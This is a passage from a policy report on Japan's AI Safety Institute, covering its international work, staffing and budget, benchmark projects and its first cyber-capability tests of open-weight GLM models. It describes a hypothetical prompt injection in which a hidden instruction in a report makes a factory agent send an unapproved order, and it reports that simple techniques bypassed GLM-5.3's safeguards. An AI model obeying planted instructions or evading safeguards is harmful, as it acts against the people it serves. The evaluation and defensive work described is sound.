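Members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the tested behaviour could cause real harm. They also left open what to prioritise on a small budget, how much to publish when the details could help an attacker, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it. The last question matters a good deal to J-AISI, whose evaluation guide is written for complete systems.

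The network met again in Seoul in July, alongside a machine-learning conference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the network's first best-practice document, recommends that evaluators check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, which the joint tests had shown to be necessary. But the document deals largely with capability, meaning how well a model performs a task, and it excludes red teaming, agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It therefore doesn't cover most of what the second and third joint tests measured.

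Singapore, Canada and France each published an article on one of the open questions, and Singapore's was about complete systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

### Japan's contribution and the turn towards security

In her July 2025 lecture slides, Murakami listed three ways Japan helps countries coordinate: comparing national guidelines, publishing guides that companies can use internationally, and building agreement at meetings. She argued that Japan could actively help keep countries' policies consistent with one another. She also presented J-AISI's map of AI safety activities, which shows how different kinds of work relate, as a Japanese-led basis for cooperation.

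Her list omits the joint tests, which are better evidence of Japanese influence than summit attendance. The teams used a Japanese dataset, and J-AISI's grading exposed weaknesses in the automated judge that would have seemed smaller in an English-only test.

J-AISI and the Cabinet Office hosted the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI on 15–16 January 2026. J-AISI's announcement, *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ*, gave its purpose as an exchange of views between safety and security bodies, large technology companies and start-ups. Speakers included Yuko Harayama, who represented three expert centres that support international work on AI, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026). J-AISI presented its industry trials to foreign guests at the forum. Its status report gives the event's aims but none of Murakami's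 remarks.

At the India summit a month later, J-AISI gave talks at the main event and at a side meeting on safety. In its message of 19 February, the Japanese government called trustworthiness the key to using AI for economic and social development ("The World and Japan" Database, 2026). This is close to Murakami's case for safety as a route to adoption. The government also said that 60 countries and regions supported the Hiroshima AI Process.

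In 2025, Britain and the United States changed the emphasis of their institutes. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. That year the British institute ran exercises with national security partners to prepare officials for new AI capabilities. CAISI's brief was to improve the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST added that CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the network's February 2026 consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work.

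In her May 2026 slides, Murakami described the British and US governments as having built their own evaluation capacity to secure a technical advantage. In her "Japan model", by contrast, companies and government create benchmarks together, and the government uses them to evaluate AI and carry out policy. The difference is one of degree, since the slides also list helping to prevent national security threats among J-AISI's proposed aims.

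### The Korean workshop and the French meeting

On 8–9 October 2026, J-AISI held its first bilateral technical workshop, with 30 researchers and engineers from J-AISI and South Korea's AI safety institute. The two countries' foreign ministries had held their first working-level meeting on AI in Tokyo that February, as South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026).

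On the first day, the Koreans presented their policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese presented their industry trials. On the second day, J-AISI explained a project to build Japanese safety benchmarks, and the Koreans described red teaming for models that handle images or sound as well as text. Akinai points out that J-AISI's detailed red-teaming example covers a text-based system, so the Korean method covered a case the Japanese guide had not worked through. The two sides also discussed evaluation across languages and cultures. J-AISI's announcement mentioned no signed agreement or plan for a joint test.

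A month later, on 9 November, the French government hosted an international meeting on AI security. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had asked other ministries to help staff J-AISI when she was a minister in 2024, joined online. She warned of cyberattacks that use AI and of people losing control of AI systems, and called international cooperation essential, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also wanted Japan to host an AI summit soon.

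Takaichi did not sign the meeting's closing document, according to *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026), an article on the German-language news site Sumikai. Jiji Press does not mention a document, so the claim that she did not sign is less well established than her speech.

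## From writing guides to testing models, 2025–2026

Besides working on J-AISI's guides, Murakami was deputy chair of the government's study group on AI rules, whose work preceded the AI Act of 2025. That role gave her a say in policy, which the ministries otherwise decide and pass on to her institute.

The government promulgated the act on 4 June 2025 and brought it fully into force on 1 September. It is mainly a law for promoting AI. According to the summary in Murakami's slides, it creates an AI strategy headquarters and requires a national plan. It also requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms, investigate cases in which AI infringes people's rights, and advise companies. Companies must cooperate with these measures, but the summary lists no fines. Murakami had said in April 2024 that she preferred an approach close to this.

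Under Article 16 the government can investigate harmful uses of AI, with technical support from J-AISI. The institute's status report for 2025 lists deepfakes and copyright infringement among the subjects it will help with. J-AISI will also supply technical information to help keep high-risk products off the market. The government remains responsible for any action against a company.

On 23 December 2025, the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which the act requires. The plan called for fundamentally strengthening J-AISI and roughly doubling its staff as soon as possible. The plan also included the technical evaluation of AI models.

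### The case for a larger institute

Four days earlier, a subcommittee of the Liberal Democratic Party's digital policy headquarters had published an emergency proposal on J-AISI. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) reproduced the text in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*. The subcommittee wanted the world's AI developers to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before release. J-AISI would at first rely on other public bodies and private firms, and later build its own research base. The subcommittee also wanted J-AISI to get better at evaluating cyberattacks that use AI, and defences against them.

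To get there, the party asked the government to quickly raise the staff from 30 to 60, using the British institute as the benchmark. It also wanted every ministry to lend people and J-AISI to be free to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. The Cabinet Office would become a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work and would provide its regular funding together with METI.

On the same day, 19 December, Prime Minister Takaichi went further and told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, "on a par with Britain", drawn from all ministries, industry and universities. The Cabinet Office compared the three institutes as follows.

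| | J-AISI | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts (April 2026 slides) | More than 200, of whom 90 are specialists (September 2025) | About 30 (2024) |
| Staff target | 200 | 300 | 80 |
| Budget | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million, about ¥20 billion (initial budget) | $10 million, about ¥1.5 billion (fiscal 2024) |

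The budget figures are not directly comparable, because the Japanese figure is a single supplementary budget and the British figure is the institute's initial funding. The American staff figure was also two years old by then, and J-AISI's status report puts CAISI's staff at about 60. The staffing ratio between Britain and Japan, at least six to one, is more reliable.

The Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI lacked the research staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and had produced only guides for companies. It said the institute did not check models for backdoors (hidden ways of triggering unwanted behaviour), deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' political thinking. It added that Japan's national research institutes had the expertise, but J-AISI had not managed to direct their work and only used the results.

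The Cabinet Office gave two examples. The National Institute of Informatics had made a dataset for safer Japanese output, and J-AISI gave it to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors had built a tool, probably aisev, that automatically checks for harmful output, and J-AISI published it as its own too.

Some of this criticism is unfair to the institute. In its founding paper for J-AISI, the Cabinet Office had not asked the institute to test particular systems, and J-AISI had rerun the Japanese part of an international test. But the examples show how much of its technical output came from contractors and partners. A body that depends on them this much would struggle to examine a new model at short notice.

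### The money and the roadmap

The government's fiscal 2025 supplementary budget gave J-AISI ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the figure in the table. The Cabinet Office transferred the money to METI on 30 January 2026, for METI to pass on to IPA, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. The money was to pay for methods of checking Japanese-language output, guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, and research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. It would also fund a study of how to evaluate frontier models, agents and robots in advance, and steps towards a dedicated test environment.

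A supplementary budget is a poor basis for hiring permanent researchers, which helps explain why the party asked for regular grants. The roadmap also fell short of Takaichi's order. It called for 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028, which is half her target. It set no date for reaching the full number. Britain was meanwhile planning for 300.

The Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend 13 people for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026. Five would work on industry guidelines, data quality and certification, three on administration, and three on security. One would handle relations with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use AI. None of them would primarily test models. J-AISI was recruiting researchers to do that, so its ability to evaluate models depends mostly on whether it can hire them.

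### Murakami's answer

On 10 March 2026 Murakami presented her plans to the companies in the Business Demonstration Working Group. In her slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (2026), she quoted Takaichi's order and wrote that J-AISI was working to become able to evaluate AI itself, like the British institute. In 2024 she had told audiences that J-AISI did no research and development.

J-AISI's restated purpose is to hold the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI, and to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use it. The institute therefore aims to help good AI products spread, make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards, and help prevent AI from endangering lives, property or national security. The first two aims continue what Murakami had been saying since her appointment, while the focus on national security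 is newer.

The work itself comes under four headings, which Murakami and the Cabinet Office share:

- making "yardsticks" for AI, such as guides, benchmarks and standards;
- having its own ability to evaluate AI;
- collecting, analysing and passing on information, including reports of incidents;
- coordinating with other countries.

Murakami presented the new mission as a little less settled than the Cabinet Office did, describing it in her May 2026 slides as under consideration. One slide lists the second task as having the ability to evaluate, but another lists it only as examining how to build an environment for evaluation.

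The "Japan model" appears in her March slides, four weeks before the Cabinet Office put it in its draft plan, so it is unclear who thought of it. It responds to three approaches abroad. Britain and the United States built testing capacity inside government, the EU relies on legislation and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through open-source software and research communities. The Cabinet Office described the Japanese version as taking the best of all three. It includes the jointly written benchmarks, the state's own ability to run them, and technical help from J-AISI with drafting voluntary rules or binding law where needed.

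The mention of binding law is a change of emphasis for Murakami, who argued in 2024 that legislation was too slow for AI. But in May she still presented soft law as the way to remove barriers to adoption.

Sharing the work makes sense for a small institute, because companies know how their products fail in use. But they might also help set the tests for their own products and favor questions their models can already answer. They could also train their models on the test items. The main protection against this is the state's own ability to evaluate models, which J-AISI had yet to build.

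In her March slides, Murakami sketches how such evaluation might work. In one scenario, a factory's AI agent reads outside reports, plans production and orders shipments. An attacker hides an instruction in a report, and the agent sends out an order nobody approved. An evaluator would check whether the agent reaches its goal, whether it creates risks along the way, and how the company responds when something goes wrong. In another scenario, a care robot pushing a wheelchair near an escalator has to choose a different route, but the same robot may take a child by the hand and use the escalator. J-AISI would generate many such situations in simulation. Both scenarios illustrate planned work, and the slides include no results.

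### JAI-Trust

The benchmarks for the Japan model are to come from JAI-Trust, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. J-AISI launched it in October 2025 under the slogan "All Japan/One Team". The project is meant to turn safety evaluation into concrete procedures from a developer's point of view. In the first months, working groups studied design principles and prepared sample data.

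Akinai lists eight groups, which presented their work at a public meeting on 21 May 2026:

- bias;
- risks from conversation with AI;
- false and misleading information;
- problems specific to one field;
- jailbreaking;
- leaks of information;
- AI agents;
- security.

Nearly 500 people attended the meeting, in person or online. Satoshi Sekine, who works at both J-AISI and the National Institute of Informatics, gave the overview. Murakami called the benchmark the foundation of J-AISI's future evaluation environment.

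If companies use the same test items and scoring rules, their results can be compared, which the evaluation guide alone cannot ensure. A Japanese benchmark can also include prompts that reflect Japanese law and customs, which translated tests often miss. But a fixed benchmark covers only the risks its writers thought of, and it needs constant revision as models improve. J-AISI will also have to decide what score is good enough.

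### What stands in the way

J-AISI acknowledged several difficulties in the status report. AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and rules on public-sector pay make them harder to recruit. The institute also calls itself a "virtual organization", spread across many bodies with different information rules and computer systems. Its layers of governance make it hard to act quickly and flexibly.

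To address the pay problem, METI and IPA were adjusting salary scales and working rules in early 2026 so that J-AISI could offer high and flexible salaries. That would remove one obstacle, but J-AISI would still be competing with AI companies for the same few people. Lending officials to J-AISI for a year or two is quicker, but they take what they learn with them when they leave.

Governance problems are harder to fix with money. Making the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor could bring steadier funding and closer links to national policy, but it would add another supervisor to an institute that already answers to many. The partner research bodies had asked for a regular forum where they could speak frankly, and experts consulted on the plan advised J-AISI to set priorities that fitted its resources. That advice seems sensible, since the institute's four tasks range from robot standards to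 chemical weapons.

Murakami's post is part-time, which is another limit now that the institute is supposed to do much more than publish guides. Her job at Sompo, however, gives her the contact with industry that her approach depends on.

### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, on 29 October 2025. The two organizations agreed to share information and good practice on evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring models' abilities and risks, and exchange views on where AI is heading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi the same day, and Murakami attended the meeting.

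The Cabinet Office's summary of the main points does not include access to models before release, but its comparison of the institutes lists agreements on pre-release testing for the American institute and privileged access to leading models for the British one. The draft plan of April 2026 also lists evaluating new products from companies with memoranda as future work. The agreement may lead to early access, but the published terms do not give J-AISI a right to it.

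J-AISI signed a second memorandum, with OpenAI, on 29 May 2026.

### Mythos and the first published tests

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's later account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish on its own. The company gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

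Murakami used the case in May to argue for testing. She wrote that the most advanced AI was beginning to find weaknesses and support attacks at a speed and scale beyond human ability. She concluded that someone needed to test such models' attack capabilities and risks in practice, and noted that the British institute was already doing so. When she cited the ransomware case in 2024, she was concerned about what AI could do for one offender, but by 2026 she was also concerned about what the models could do by themselves.

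In October J-AISI published its first results on this question, covering open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives a detailed account. On 2 October J-AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with two Claude models and concluded that advanced attack skills had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

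Z.ai had already released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. J-AISI tested it on the same benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. For each task, the model writes attack code and submits it to a grading tool, which runs the code to see what it can do. Scores go from 0 to 16, and 16 means the attacker can run any code they choose. The model had one attempt at each task, with up to 300 exchanges.

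At first GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, well below the older model's 2.80. J-AISI's staff found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, then retested both GLM models.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
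| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

J-AISI's correction is a good sign, because an evaluator who looked only at the score would have reported that the new model was almost harmless. It also shows how fragile such results are. J-AISI changed all three settings together, so it could not tell which one mattered. The Claude score comes from the earlier comparison, so GLM-5.3's lead over Claude is less certain than its lead over GLM-5.2. Still, Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3 was about 8.70, and CAISI's was about 9.8, though CAISI counted the best of three attempts.

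The test was easier than a real break-in because V8 ran alone, without the browser's other protections. The models may also have seen published attacks on these known weaknesses during training. J-AISI also warned that a low score does not prove that an open-weight model lacks the ability, because an attacker can give it better tools and instructions.

Fasano and colleagues tested the safeguards on GLM-5.3, which J-AISI had not done. Simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it would be useful for a public institute to test the same safeguards.

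Japan was later than its partners. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, twelve weeks before J-AISI's note, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it estimated that GLM-5.2 and another open model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

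The GLM weights were public, so J-AISI did not need early access for this work. It also did not need a large computing budget, since running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours. The tests show that J-AISI can now evaluate a model and find errors in its own method, but they are weaker evidence that it could examine an unreleased frontier model. The benchmark did not come from JAI-Trust.

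J-AISI also turned the results into advice for companies. Security staff usually decide which weaknesses to fix first based on technical severity and evidence of real attacks. J-AISI proposed that they also consider what AI models can do with each weakness, after checking whether the company uses the affected product and has installed the update. It named the method AI-MEVIS and acknowledged that it had not tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

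### The position in December 2026

J-AISI's July 2026 introduction still listed Murakami as director, and Akinai again named her as part-time director on 23 October. By July her three deputies were Sekine, Hiramoto, and Suguru Nishimura, who had also taken over as secretary general. J-AISI had reorganised its secretariat from six teams into three, one for planning, one for evaluation and research, and one for security.

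The last confirmed staff count is about 30, from March 2026. In May, Murakami presented a plan to increase the staff to 60.

The government published a draft revision of the Basic Plan in June, six months after the first version. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that officials had models such as Mythos in mind when they warned of the growing risk of cyberattacks. The officials proposed working more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers, and wanted Cabinet approval soon after a public consultation. Neither that approval nor a legal change to make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of J-AISI has been confirmed.
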